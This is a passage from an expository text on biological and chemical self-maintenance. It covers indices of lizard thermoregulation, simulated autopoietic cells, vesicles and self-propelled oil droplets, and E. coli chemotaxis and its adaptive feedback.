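The preferred range is slightly less certain than figures given to a tenth of a degree suggest. *Seasonal variation of behavioural thermoregulation in a fossorial salamander (Ambystoma maculatum)* (2024) reports that the temperature salamanders selected changed over eight hours in the gradient, so a two-hour trial would have given a different result. The paper suggests that the animals were probably recovering from handling and learning their way around.

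### The index of Hertz, Huey and Stevenson

Hertz, Huey and Stevenson (1993), in *Evaluating temperature regulation by field-active ectotherms*, combined body temperatures, model temperatures and the preferred range in one procedure. (An ectotherm is an animal that gets its heat mainly from outside.) A temperature inside the preferred range counts as a deviation of zero, and a temperature outside it counts as the distance to the nearest edge. The index is

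$E = 1 - d_b/d_e$

where $d_b$ is the mean deviation of the lizards' body temperatures and $d_e$ is the mean deviation of the models' temperatures.

Suppose the preferred range is 31 to 34 °C and three lizards are at 30, 32 and 36 °C. Their deviations are 1, 0 and 2 °C, so the mean, $d_b$, is 1 °C. If the models deviate by 4 °C on average, then $E = 1 - 1/4 = 0.75$, so the lizards avoided three-quarters of the deviation they would have had by settling at random. A perfect regulator scores 1, and an animal that does no better than the models scores 0. A negative score means the animal was usually in worse places than it would have chosen at random.

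Hertz and colleagues called this measure effectiveness and distinguished it from precision (how little body temperature varies) and accuracy (how close it stays to the preferred range). If 28 °C happened to suit the lizards in the 28 °C forest, they could be both precise and accurate without being effective at all. Hertz and colleagues tried the procedure on three species of anole in Puerto Rico and judged it superior to earlier methods.

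### What the ratio hides

$E$ can misleadingly give very different situations the same score and very similar situations different scores. The invented numbers below show how.

| Models' mean deviation, $d_e$ | Lizards' mean deviation, $d_b$ | $E$ | $d_e - d_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 1 °C | 0.75 | 3 °C |
| 12 °C | 3 °C | 0.75 | 9 °C |
| 0.4 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.75 | 0.3 °C |
| 0.4 °C | 0.8 °C | −1 | −0.4 °C |
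| 0 °C | 0 °C | No value | 0 °C |

Lizards in the second row avoid 9 °C of deviation. Those in the third row avoid a third of a degree, which they could easily do by accident. Lizards in the fourth row are less than a degree from their preferred range, yet judging by their score, they seem to be seeking out bad places. The formula divides by zero in the last row.

Blouin-Demers and Weatherhead (2001), in *Thermal ecology of the black rat snake Elaphe obsoleta*, encountered such problems after collecting about 150,000 body temperatures from 53 wild snakes in Ontario. They proposed replacing the ratio with the difference $d_e - d_b$. Blouin-Demers and Nadeau's *The cost–benefit model of thermoregulation does not predict lizard thermoregulatory behavior* (2005) repeated the call to abandon $E$. It credits Hertz and colleagues with noticing two of the problems themselves: $E$ is undefined in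 a perfect habitat, and interpreting it requires knowing $d_b$ and $d_e$.

The difference is easier to interpret, but its value of zero in the last row of the table is no more informative than the missing $E$. In a habitat that is always at the preferred temperature, a lizard that regulates its temperature and one that doesn't have the same body temperature, so no formula applied to those temperatures can distinguish them. The experimenter has to change the habitat or look for some other sign of choice.

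The difference also can never exceed $d_e$. Perfect regulators would score 12 °C in a habitat where the models were 12 °C outside the preferred range, and 1 °C in a habitat where they were 1 °C outside it. The lizards in the first habitat have corrected more, but it would be odd to say that they regulate twelve times as well.

Blouin-Demers and Nadeau tested a theory that Huey and Montgomery Slatkin put forward in 1976. It predicts that lizards should regulate less where regulation takes more time and energy. Blouin-Demers and Nadeau plotted $d_b$ against $d_e$ for 20 species of lizard that are active by day. If lizards did nothing, the two would be equal and the slope would be 1. If they stopped regulating in difficult habitats, the slope should be steeper than 1. The main result was a slope of −0.03, or 0.17 after correcting for the similarity of related species. Lizards in habitats far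 from their preferred temperature were about as close to it as lizards in comfortable ones.

Blouin-Demers and Nadeau conclude that regulation was more effective in the worse habitats. That follows if effectiveness means $d_e - d_b$, although much of the pattern would appear whenever all the species ended up about equally close to their preferred ranges. Their explanation is that a lizard in a harsh place has to regulate carefully or die. But any species that regulated badly in harsh places would have died out there and be missing from the sample. They call the comparison a first step and ask for data on the same individuals under different costs of regulation.

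They also call $E$ superfluous because it correlates with the other measures, at 0.76 with $d_e - d_b$. This argument is less convincing, because a correlation of 0.76 leaves more than 40% of the variance unshared, so the two measures will often rank species differently. Reporting $d_b$ and $d_e$ separately, as both sides recommend, lets readers compute whichever measure they want.

### A baseline that moves

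A copper model left on hot ground records the temperature a lizard would eventually reach if it stayed there, but a real lizard may move on long before it gets that hot. Seebacher and Shine (2004), in *Evaluating thermoregulation in reptiles*, warned that ignoring this difference could lead to serious misreadings of field data for larger reptiles, which heat and cool slowly. They derived corrections for body mass and speed of movement.

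Vickers and Schwarzkopf went further and simulated a lizard that wanders at random. They laid out 100 small temperature loggers on 100 square metres of ground and recorded every two minutes. The simulated lizard started in a random square and at each second either stayed or stepped into a neighbouring square, without regard to temperature. Its body temperature followed

$T_b(i) = T_e(i) + (T_b(i-1) - T_e(i))\,e^{-Kt}$

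where $T_b(i)$ is body temperature at step $i$, $T_e(i)$ is the temperature of the square it is in, $t$ is the length of the step, and $K$ describes how quickly the body responds. For these skinks, $K$ was 0.005, with time in seconds. A skink at 30 °C that steps onto ground at 50 °C would therefore be at about 35 °C after one minute and 45 °C after five. A stationary model would report 50 °C in both cases.

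The simulation also let Vickers and Schwarzkopf treat heat and cold differently. Hertz and colleagues' index counts a degree too hot and a degree too cold as equally bad. One of the species, the closed-litter rainbow skink, has upper and lower critical limits of 44.5 °C and 11.4 °C. It is in mortal danger about 11 °C above its preferred range, but its lower limit is 20 °C below that range. Vickers and Schwarzkopf converted temperatures into a score that is 1 in the preferred range and 0 at either limit, and falls more steeply on the hot side.

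At Pormpuraaw, a hot site in tropical Queensland, every simulated skink had passed 44.5 °C by 11:30 a.m. The real skinks caught in the middle of the day all scored above 0.8, but before about 10 a.m. real skinks did no better than the simulated ones. They seem to have started regulating when the heat made it necessary, and a single daily average would have obscured this change.

At the milder site, near Townsville, random wandering gave scores close to 1 for much of the day, and real skinks of a second species sometimes did worse. Vickers and Schwarzkopf suggest that these skinks were giving priority to other activities, such as looking for food or mates. This is plausible, but skinks that are poor at regulating could have the same temperatures.

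The contrast at Pormpuraaw is very large, though the baseline probably exaggerates it somewhat. The loggers lay on the surface, so the simulated skinks had no burrows or other shelters to wander into. A real skink that hid from a bird would have cooled down even if it wasn't trying to regulate its temperature.

"What would happen if the animal did nothing" therefore has several meanings. A motionless lizard, a lizard dropped in a random place and a lizard that wanders at random will have different temperatures. The random walk is often the fairest comparison because it keeps the movement but removes the choice of places, as Powers's expected variance did for the hand on the stick. In every version, the passive stand-in needs the same thermal properties as the animal and access to the same places at the same times. If researchers put eleven models in the sun and two in the shade in a mostly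 shaded forest, any lizard there would appear to regulate its temperature very well.

The timing of the measurements also matters. Lizards that come out only in the cool of the morning are controlling their exposure to heat, but a researcher who records the models only while lizards are active will leave the midday heat out of the baseline. The habitat will then appear milder than it is, and the lizards will appear to do little to regulate their temperature.

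### Rearranging the shade

All of these comparisons leave the lizard's opportunities to regulate its temperature unchanged. Michael Sears, Michael Angilletta and colleagues changed them, having predicted from simulations that lizards would regulate more accurately if the places they needed were scattered rather than clustered (*Configuration of the thermal landscape determines thermoregulatory performance of ectotherms*, 2016).

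They tested this in nine fenced arenas in New Mexico, each 20 metres square. They stretched equal areas of shade cloth over the arenas as one large clump, four medium patches or sixteen small ones, according to ASU News' *Global-warming data not enough to predict animal extinction* (2016). The Wildlife Society's *Patchy shade helps lizards survive the heat* reports that the study used 54 Yarrow's spiny lizards with temperature recorders implanted in their abdomens. Each group spent two days in each shade arrangement. When the shade was in one clump, the lizards' body temperatures varied 12% more and they had to travel farther.

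An effect of 12% is modest, as one might expect when the lizards could still walk to the shade, but the usual baseline does not account for it. Models placed at random would deviate from the preferred range by about the same amount whether the shade was in one piece or sixteen, because the total shaded area was the same. $E$ would fall in the clumped arena, and a researcher who knew only $d_b$ and $d_e$ might conclude that those lizards were worse regulators. Sears and Angilletta (2015) had already criticised $d_e$ on these grounds in *Costs and benefits of thermoregulation revisited*, after simulations in which the variety and arrangement of temperatures mattered as much as their mean.

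A later experiment in the same kind of arena made lizards less willing to move. In *The structure of the thermal landscape determined behavioural and physiological responses*, Rusch, Sears and Angilletta (2023) used 72 male spiny lizards and shaded 36% of each arena, either as one patch of 12 by 12 metres or as four patches of 6 by 6 metres. In some treatments, an electric motor pulled a model red-tailed hawk over the arena along one of several lines, twice an hour at random times. They tracked where the lizards went, recorded body temperature every ten minutes, and measured corticosterone, a hormone associated with stress.

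Lizards exposed to the hawk moved less, regulated their temperature less well and had more corticosterone in their blood. All three effects were smaller with four patches of shade than with one. Without the hawk, lizards with four patches moved less than those with one but regulated their temperature better, presumably because the nearest shade was closer.

This comes close to a restricted-action test. The hawk barely changed the sun and shade, so the passive baseline stayed the same, but the lizards were less active and controlled their temperature less well. This is good evidence that they were regulating it by moving. It is not quite conclusive, because a frightened lizard may also change what it is trying to do, and an experimenter cannot fix a lizard's choices as precisely as a computer can fix the position of a control stick.

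### From temperature to survival

Like Powers's test, Hertz and colleagues' index measures regulation, so researchers need other evidence to show that a lizard's regulation keeps it alive. Some of that evidence comes from the baseline itself, when it is lethal. At Pormpuraaw, a skink that wandered at random on the surface would probably have died before noon. San Esteban Island in Mexico, home of the large lizard *Sauromalus varius*, is even hotter. *The ultimate challenge to climate change* (2025) reports ground temperatures there of up to 62.4 °C, with deep shelters such as caves as much as 27.7 °C cooler than ground in the sun. These measurements are of the ground rather than of lizards, but an animal that ignored the heat would presumably not survive long.

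The link is weaker in milder places, because a lizard can leave its preferred range without being in danger. *Habitat heterogeneity affects the thermal ecology of an endangered lizard* (2021) studied *Gambelia sila*, whose preferred range was 33.2 to 37.9 °C. In June and July, the operative temperature in open sunlight was above the lizards' panting threshold for several hours. The lizards retreated under shrubs or into burrows, and their mean temperature never passed that threshold, though it was slightly above the preferred range for most of their active day. Their temperature regulation was less accurate in summer than in May, but they may still have avoided harmful temperatures.

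A direct test of survival would prevent one group of lizards from choosing their places and count how many died. A second group would be confined at a suitable temperature for comparison, like the anaesthetised mouse on its heated pad. None of the field studies above did this. The simulated skinks substitute for the first group, but the deaths predicted for them are only as reliable as the simulation's heat equation and map of the ground.

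Better temperature control also does not necessarily mean a longer life. Rusch and colleagues' lizards regulated their temperature poorly when a simulated hawk was present, but with a real hawk that might have been safer. The experiment measured temperature, movement and a hormone, so it does not show whether keeping still would have saved more lizards than the poorer temperature control would have killed.

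## Flames, droplets, vesicles and simulated cells

Chemists and programmers have built things much simpler than a lizard that make some of their own parts or move towards their own fuel. Programmers can list every reaction in a simulation, whereas nobody can list everything a lizard does to stay alive. Few people would call any of these simpler things alive, so a test that they pass as easily as a lizard does cannot be a test for life, though it may still detect self-maintenance.

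### The simulated cell of 1974

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated their definition with a computer simulation of a minimal case. It takes place on a grid of squares, most of which hold a particle of raw material called substrate. One square holds a catalyst. The particles wander at random, and two reactions change them:

$K + 2S \rightarrow K + L, \quad L \rightarrow 2S$

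where $K$ is the catalyst, $S$ is substrate and $L$ is a link. When two substrate particles are next to the catalyst, they can become one link, which leaves a hole where the other particle was. Sooner or later, every link decays back into substrate. Links can also bond to one another. Each has room for two bonds, so bonded links form chains, and a chain sometimes closes into a ring.

A ring around the catalyst works as a membrane. Substrate can pass through it, but links and the catalyst cannot, so the catalyst keeps receiving substrate and making links. When a link in the membrane decays, a loose link from inside may drift into the gap and bond to the two ends. If none arrives in time, the catalyst can escape and the cell falls apart.

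The passive baseline for this cell is the chance that its membrane stays whole without repair. If the membrane has sixteen links, and each has one chance in a thousand of decaying at each step, the baseline is about 20% after 100 steps and about 0.03% after 500. A cell that usually lasts for thousands of steps must be replacing its links.

It is less clear that the cell is autopoietic. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, concludes that the cells in the original 1974 model are not, but that those in an extended version are. One gap in the original is that no reaction makes the catalyst. The programmer puts it there, and the cell can't replace it or make another for a daughter cell. Von Kamp's version adds autocatalysis (a reaction whose product speeds up its own production) and a way for cells to divide.

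### The rule missing from the published model

The published description of the model was also incomplete. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm in order to reimplement it, and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results published with it. When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, they found that the cells depended on an interaction they call chain-based bond inhibition, which the 1974 article did not document. They rediscovered it only by studying unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

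Chain-based bond inhibition keeps loose links inside the simulated cell, where they can repair the membrane. Roughly, the rule is that a free link cannot bond while it is next to a link that already has both its bonds. The cell is only a few squares across, so a free link inside it is nearly always next to the membrane and stays loose. When the membrane breaks, the links on either side of the gap have each lost a bond, and a free link that drifts between them can attach. Without the rule, links inside the cell bond to each other soon after the catalyst makes them. Bonded links do not move in the original model, so the inside of the cell fills up with short, fixed chains, and there are no loose links to drift into a gap.

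For 23 years, anyone who programmed the model from the article alone would have built a cell that could not reliably repair itself. McMullin and Varela concluded that researchers should publish complete software along with their results.

The omission also amounts to an accidental restricted-action test. The amount of substrate, the action of the catalyst and the rate of link decay are all unchanged, but repair fails, so a supply of material is not enough to keep the membrane whole. However, bond inhibition applies to every link on the grid, so removing it changes the chemistry of the whole simulated world. To disable a single cell, the programmer could immobilize the loose links inside it.

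### Vesicles that grow, hold steady or dissolve

Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich made a chemical counterpart to the simulated cell, using vesicles, which are tiny bags of water whose walls are double layers of fatty molecules. In *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis* (2001), Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi ran two competing reactions on vesicles of oleate, a soap made from the main fatty acid in olive oil. One reaction builds the wall when oleic anhydride, which does not dissolve in water, binds to it and reacts with water to form fresh oleate. The other destroys the wall when osmium tetroxide oxidises oleate to dihydroxystearic acid, which does not form vesicles. An iron compound keeps regenerating the osmium tetroxide, so a small amount can destroy a lot of oleate.

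If wall molecules are produced faster than they are destroyed, the walls gain material, and the vesicles grow and divide. If destruction is faster, the vesicles shrink and eventually collapse. If the two rates are equal, the total amount of wall stays constant while new molecules replace old ones. This steady state is the homeostasis in the article's title.

The vesicles' material turns over, unlike that of a ball at the bottom of a bowl. But if the chemists stopped both reactions, the vesicles would stay intact for a long time, because oleate forms vesicles spontaneously in mildly alkaline water. Production counteracts only the oxidation, which the chemists added. An animal cell, by contrast, may burst when its ion pumps stop, even if nobody adds a destructive chemical.

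### Balance or regulation

Equal rates produce a steady size, but they do not show that anything is regulating it. Let $m$ be the amount of oleate in the walls, $p$ the amount produced per hour and $d$ the amount destroyed per hour, so that

$m' = p - d$

Suppose $m$ is 100 units, and $p$ and $d$ are both 5. An experimenter could disturb this state by removing 20 units of wall, or by adding enough oxidant to speed up destruction by a fifth. The result depends on what sets the two rates, as these invented cases show.

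| What sets the rates | After losing 20 units | After destruction becomes a fifth faster |
|---|---|---|
| Both are fixed | Stays at 80 | Loses 1 unit an hour and is gone after 100 hours |
| Production is fixed, destruction is proportional to $m$ | Returns to 100 | Settles at 83 |
| Both are proportional to $m$ | Stays at 80 | Halves about every 69 hours |
| Production keeps rising while $m$ is below 100 and falling while it is above; destruction is proportional to $m$ | Returns to 100 | Returns to 100, with production up from 5 to 6 |

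Only the vesicles in the last row regulate their size. Those in the second row are the most misleading, because they pass a simple recovery test by regaining their size. They do so because a smaller wall loses less material, while their production always stays at 5. To detect this, the experimenter has to change one rate and measure whether the other follows.

In the oleate experiment, the chemists control the rates of oleate production and destruction through the amounts of anhydride and oxidant they add, and adding oxidant does not bring in more anhydride. The anhydride binds to the vesicle walls, so a loss of wall would probably slow production, whereas a regulator would speed it up. "Homeostasis" therefore seems too strong a word for the steady state if it implies regulation.

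*A synthetic metabolic network for physicochemical homeostasis* describes vesicles containing a pathway that makes ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The ATP level stayed constant as the load on the system varied. If the load changed how much ATP was consumed, production must have changed to match. But the researchers, rather than the vesicles, built the pathway, so the vesicles resemble a thermostat more than a cell.

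Luisi did not regard autopoietic vesicles as alive. In 2004, Michel Bitbol and Luisi argued that a living thing must have cognition as well as autopoiesis. They used "cognition" in Maturana and Varela's very broad sense, to mean an interaction through which an organism and its environment define each other. Its lowest level is metabolism, the uptake and exchange of the organism's usual materials. At a higher level, an organism changes its pattern of reactions when it meets an unfamiliar molecule. Bitbol and Luisi compared a microbe with a vesicle that takes up a precursor and uses it to reproduce, and concluded that a system could be autopoietic without even the lowest level of cognition.

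"Cognition" is a strange name for metabolism, and a critic could object that Bitbol and Luisi have only named what the vesicle lacks. Their higher level of cognition is more useful to an experimenter, who can test for it by adding an unfamiliar molecule and checking whether the reactions change in a way that helps the system. The oleate vesicles have only one way of making their wall, so they would have no reactions to change in response.

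### Droplets that move towards their fuel

Unlike these vesicles, some oil droplets can propel themselves. Martin Hanczyc's first experiments, according to Scientific American's *Oil droplets mimic early life*, used nitrobenzene oil in strongly alkaline water, with oleic anhydride as the fuel. The anhydride reacts with water at the droplet's surface and changes the surface tension there. If the reaction runs faster on one side, the tension becomes uneven, and liquid flows along the surface towards the side with higher tension. This flow circulates the oil inside the droplet and pushes the droplet through the water. The circulation also carries fresh anhydride to the surface, which keeps the reaction going.

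Alkaline water speeds up the reaction, so in a pH gradient the droplet's more alkaline side has a stronger effect on the flow, and the droplet turns and moves that way. The gradient is the disturbance in this experiment, and the droplet recovers a favourable position. A passive baseline would be a droplet of the same oil in the same gradient but without fuel. Outside forces pull some droplets along gradients, and the fuel-free droplet would show whether that was happening here.

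In *Towards an enactive origin of life*, Virgo presents two droplet experiments as examples of how to study autopoiesis in a prebiotic setting. In the 2007 experiment by Hanczyc, Toyota and colleagues, the droplets carried their own fuel. Some of them changed into layered aggregates resembling vesicles during the reaction, so the activity that kept them moving did not always preserve them as droplets. In 2009, Toyota and colleagues put the fuel in the surrounding water instead. Their droplets were 10 to 140 micrometres across and initially moved at 3 to 40 micrometres per second. Each dragged a cluster of tiny waste droplets behind it and shed them when they grew large enough. If waste covered its whole surface, the droplet stopped.

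A droplet also stops when its fuel runs out, but it does not disappear. In the 2009 experiment, the droplets stayed the same size throughout. Only the circulation of the oil and the movement it causes depend on continuing activity. A test for self-maintenance will therefore give a different result for the droplet than for the circulation.

### Beads that form wires

In 2015, Kondepudi and colleagues reported on metal beads partly submerged in a dish of oil. Under a high voltage, the beads gather into branching chains that conduct charge across the dish. If someone breaks a chain, the beads re-form it. If the voltage changes more steeply in one part of the dish than elsewhere, the chain moves to span that part, where it carries more current and the forces holding it together are stronger.

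When the power is off, no current flows and nothing draws the beads back together after a knock. The beads are undamaged and can form a chain again when the power returns. The chain did not make the beads, so it is not autopoietic and is even further from a cell than the oleate vesicles are. The chain's movement is also easier to explain passively than a droplet's, because a droplet can carry its own fuel, whereas the electric field both powers the beads and pulls on them. A compass needle also swings when someone brings a magnet near it, but the beads' movement increases the current on which the chain depends.

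### Behaviour before genes

In 2023, researchers argued in *Origins of Life and Evolution of Biospheres* that behaviour of this kind may be older than genes, because the mechanism is simple enough to have existed before evolution by natural selection. They call self-moving droplets, bead chains and similar systems ante-organisms, meaning that they come before organisms, but they do not claim that life descended from any of these systems.

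The usual account of the origin of life begins with self-copying molecules such as RNA and requires an environment that stays suitable for a long time. It also doesn't easily explain how complexity built up, because shorter molecules copy faster and crowd out longer ones. If early chemical systems could move to wherever their own reactions ran best, they would have depended less on luck.

The researchers call this viability-based behaviour, because the system responds to how well its own processes are running. It needs no sensor for acidity, temperature or poison, since anything that slows the reactions on one side will turn it away from that side. They illustrate this with simulated spots of a chemical $V$ that makes more of itself from a food chemical $U$:

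$2V + U \rightarrow 3V$

A spot grows on the side with more of its food, $U$, and shrinks on the other, so it creeps towards the food. Simulated spots also move away from a toxin that inhibits the reaction.

Their account makes a testable prediction. If acid sped up a droplet's reaction instead of alkali, and nothing else changed, the droplet should move towards acid. A compass needle would still point north even if doing so became bad for it. This is a good reason to distinguish droplets from compass needles, though it does not show that such behaviour contributed to the origin of life. The researchers also accept that the droplet responds only to immediate conditions, so it will move towards water that speeds up its reaction now even if something there will destroy it later.

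### Cutting the supply and cutting the action

To find out whether a system's own action helps to secure its energy supply, the experimenter has to leave the supply in place and block the action. Many accounts of these systems point out that they stop when the supply is cut, but so does a vat of chemicals that depends on external pumps.

Covering Bickhard's candle flame with a jar cuts off both its oxygen and its convection. In weightlessness, hot air does not rise, so there is no such convection, but there is plenty of oxygen at first. Astronauts have found that candles can still burn there for a while, with small, dim, rounded flames. So convection helps a flame, but diffusion can supply enough oxygen to keep it burning for a time.

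The equivalent test for a droplet is to hold it in place in the gradient and measure whether its reaction stops sooner than a free droplet's. Holding a droplet still should be possible, because Toyota and colleagues noticed that droplets stuck to the glass did not move. The experimenter could also carry a stuck droplet into more alkaline water. If its reaction then lasted as long as a free droplet's, the benefit of moving would come from the new position, and holding the droplet would have done no harm. For the beads, the experimenter would hold the chain still with the voltage on, shift the steepest part of the field, and compare the current with that in a free chain.

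A 2009 simulation by Egbert and colleagues comes close to such a test. Its agent is a disc whose metabolism needs two substances. Each substance depends on a different resource, and the resources lie in different places. The disc moves towards whichever side is producing more, which is enough to make it travel back and forth between the resources. Without movement, it could not keep its metabolism going, although both resources would still be available. If the disc lost its store of one substance halfway through a journey, it would turn round and go back for more.

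A system can pass a restricted-action test without being a regulator. Ice reflects more sunlight than bare ground, so an ice cap cools its surroundings and can survive in a climate slightly too warm for a new one to form. Painting it black would remove this effect and might melt it, which would count as passing the test. Yet as the climate warms, the ice shrinks and cools its surroundings less, whereas a regulator would do more to cool them.

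The 2023 paper uses the ice cap to explain a surprising result of Inman Harvey's. Under broad conditions, if a thing affects a local variable that its survival depends on, the effect widens the range of outside conditions it can survive or leaves that range unchanged. For example, if ice warmed its surroundings instead of cooling them, it would melt back, but the warming would weaken as the ice shrank, and some ice would remain wherever bare ground was below freezing. An experimenter should therefore expect many things to outlast their passive baseline without any mechanism that selection or a designer has tuned for that purpose.

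### McMullin's collision test

All these tests assume that the experimenter knows where one system ends and the next begins, which is a problem for chemistry in particular. The molecules in a collectively autocatalytic set catalyse one another's production, so the set as a whole makes more of itself. But if the set is dissolved in a flask, the glass holds it together.

*Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (McMullin, 2000) describes autopoiesis roughly as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". An autopoietic network must produce whatever confines it, and the confinement should be able to keep it separate from another network organised in the same way. McMullin's informal test is to bring two such networks together and see whether they remain two. Only requiring a network to stand out from a disorderly background would be too weak a test, since a puddle stands out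 from a dry road but merges with the next puddle. Two marbles would also remain two, so the test is useful only for things already known to produce themselves.

In a 2024 preprint, *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, Kliska and Nehaniv applied the test to simulated clusters that have no membrane. The clusters consist of hubs, which can hold up to four bonds, and connectors, which can hold two. A hub turns two particles of food into a connector, and it can split into two hubs by consuming two connectors bonded to it. Both kinds of particle eventually decay back into food. The simulation began with 1,000 food particles, one red hub and one blue hub. Every new particle took the colour of the hub that made it. The colours did not affect the reactions and only showed whether the descendants of the two hubs had mixed.

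Kliska and Nehaniv ran three versions, blocking more ways of forming bonds each time.

| Bonding | Do clusters fuse? | Do colours mix? | Clusters in the later part of the run | Share of all matter in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose ends and free connectors can both bond | Yes | Yes | One large cluster that keeps breaking and rejoining | 97% |
| Only free connectors can bond | No | Connectors only | About 65 | 81% |
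| Neither can bond | No | No | About 54 | 61% |

In the last version, a cluster can add a connector only at the moment one of its own hubs makes it. Kliska and Nehaniv conclude that these clusters are autopoietic even though they have no membrane. The clusters remained separate but captured much less of the available matter as a result. Each set of results comes from a sample run in which both colours survived, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

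Loose ends that can bond let a cluster reattach a part that has broken off, but they also make it fuse with other clusters. The clusters that repair damage best therefore fail the collision test, which is passed only by clusters that have lost a means of repair. An experimenter who measured only recovery would rank the three versions for individuality in roughly the wrong order.

Kliska and Nehaniv doubt that anyone could apply the test so cleanly outside a simulation. They relied on the colours and a complete record of the bonds, and a chemist would have neither. Their verdict on the middle version also depends on whether the observer counts connectors as parts of the cluster or as food. If they are food, clusters can absorb each other's connectors and still pass. An observer who sees no fusion also can't tell whether it is impossible or just rare. They suggest measuring how far a system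 maintains its individuality instead of giving a yes or no verdict. Both the male and the female of some deep-sea anglerfish would fail a strict collision test, because the male attaches himself to the female, their skins fuse and their circulations eventually join.

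## Swimming bacteria and the dispute over biological agency

The oil droplets and the simulated disc of the last section change direction when their own reactions speed up or slow down. *Escherichia coli*, the gut bacterium on which biologists have done most of this work, mostly does not steer this way, although its metabolism is far richer than theirs. It has receptors for a small number of chemicals, and it swims up gradients of those chemicals whether or not it can live on them. This makes it a difficult case for the view that every organism is an agent, and a useful one for working out what that view predicts.

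### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres long and has several flagella, thin filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart. The cell then tumbles for roughly a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, nearly random direction.

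The cell cannot steer towards food. It can only delay its next tumble, which it does when the concentration of an attractant has been rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it. After one run each way, which takes a little over two seconds, it is 4 micrometres, or two body lengths, further up the gradient. Biologists call this drift chemotaxis.

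In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that the related bacterium *Salmonella* compares the current concentration of an attractant with that of the recent past. They quickly mixed cells into a stronger solution of attractant, so the concentration jumped but was the same everywhere. The cells still swam smoothly for a while, as they do when swimming up a gradient, and then went back to tumbling at the usual rate.

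Inside the cell, CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY, which then makes the motors turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the next tumble comes later. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that in this kind of signalling the chemical need not enter the cell. The receptor changes shape, and that change affects what happens inside. The receptor therefore responds to how well a molecule fits it, whether or not the cell can use the molecule.

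### The return to baseline

When a cell swims into a rich, uniform patch of attractant, its tumbling rate drops and then climbs back to about the earlier value, although the attractant is still present. This takes seconds after a small change and minutes after a large one. If binding alone set the tumbling rate, the cell would keep running for as long as it stayed in the patch and would respond little to further increases in attractant. The enzymes CheR and CheB bring the rate back. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes them.

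Barkai and Leibler (1997) found a simple arrangement that would make the return exact. In their model, CheR works at a constant rate $R$, whatever the receptors are doing. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, at a rate $B$ times the activity $a$. Methylation therefore stops changing only when

$R = Ba, \quad \text{so} \quad a = R/B$

The activity at which the system settles does not depend on the concentration of attractant. If $R$ is 2 and $B$ is 10, the activity settles at 0.2 in both plain buffer and strong aspartate, and only the number of methyl groups that hold it there differs. Yi and colleagues (2000) recognised this as integral feedback, the arrangement in the cursor model with one integrator, and argued that an exact return that survives changes in the parts requires some form of it. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback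 regulations of protein level*, biochemical models usually get such a loop by letting the output drive the production of a molecule that something else removes at a fixed rate. In Barkai and Leibler's model, methyl groups are instead added at a fixed rate and removed at a rate that rises with the output.

Doubling $R$ in the example doubles the activity to 0.4, both before the aspartate arrives and after the cell has adapted to it. The model thus predicts that changing the amount of CheR should change how often a cell tumbles but not whether it returns to its original tumbling rate after adapting. Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999. They engineered cells to make from about half to about fifty times the normal amount of CheR, gave them a saturating dose of aspartate, and measured how often they tumbled. The resting tumbling rate and the time the cells took to adapt varied several-fold,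 but the ratio between the tumbling rates before the dose and after adaptation stayed close to 1.

The tumbling rate returns to its baseline while the disturbance is still present, which is good evidence of regulation. A receptor that did not compensate would stay away from its baseline, like the passive version of the cursor model. Experimenters can also measure the compensation, because receptors carry more methyl groups in stronger attractant. Cells without CheR and CheB fail to recover. Recovery persists even with fifty times the normal amount of one enzyme, which would not happen if it depended on a chance match between the original numbers.

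Calling the adaptation "exact" slightly overstates it. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that a near-perfect return may be good enough for a living cell. *E. coli* does not adapt fully to large doses of serine. A signal can also return without feedback if an attractant triggers both a response and a slower process that inhibits it, although in simple versions the return depends on how well the inhibition matches the response. The CheR experiment is therefore more informative than the return alone.

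Here the cell regulates the activity of its receptors. That activity would return to baseline just as well in a uniform solution of an attractant the cell could not digest. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* reverses the usual account, treating the exact return as a consequence of measuring changes over time, which a cell needs to do to climb a gradient. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the receptors also become less sensitive as the concentration rises, so the cell responds to proportional changes. A step from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a step from 100 to 110.

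A swimming cell rarely meets a constant concentration. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, note that each change of direction affects what the receptors meet next, so the cell's behaviour can keep them operating away from their resting state. A cell that steadily climbs a gradient has a lasting error, much like the cursor model under a ramp. The return to baseline keeps the cell's sensory system within its working range, but does not guarantee that the cell finds food.

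### Adler's useless attractants

The American biochemist Julius Adler took up that matter in *Science* in 1969. Biologists had not yet ruled out that bacteria detected a chemical by metabolising it and responding to the extra energy. Adler filled a thin glass capillary with a solution of the chemical, put its open end into a suspension of *E. coli*, and later counted the cells that had swum inside. Some cells enter by chance, so he needed a capillary without the chemical for comparison.

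Cells gathered in capillaries containing chemicals they could hardly metabolise, including some closely related to sugars they live on. Fucose, for example, resembles galactose closely enough to bind to the same protein, but gives the cell practically nothing. Mutants that could not break down galactose still swam towards it. If the cells were following improvements in their own metabolism, only usable chemicals should have attracted them.

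*E. coli* readily used some other chemicals but was not attracted to them, even though some were the first breakdown products of chemicals that did attract it. Attractants still worked when the surrounding liquid already held plenty of other food, which should have made any extra energy hard to notice. Adler also had mutants that metabolised a particular chemical normally but no longer responded to it. He concluded that metabolism was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction, and that the cells must detect the chemicals directly, using what he called chemoreceptors.

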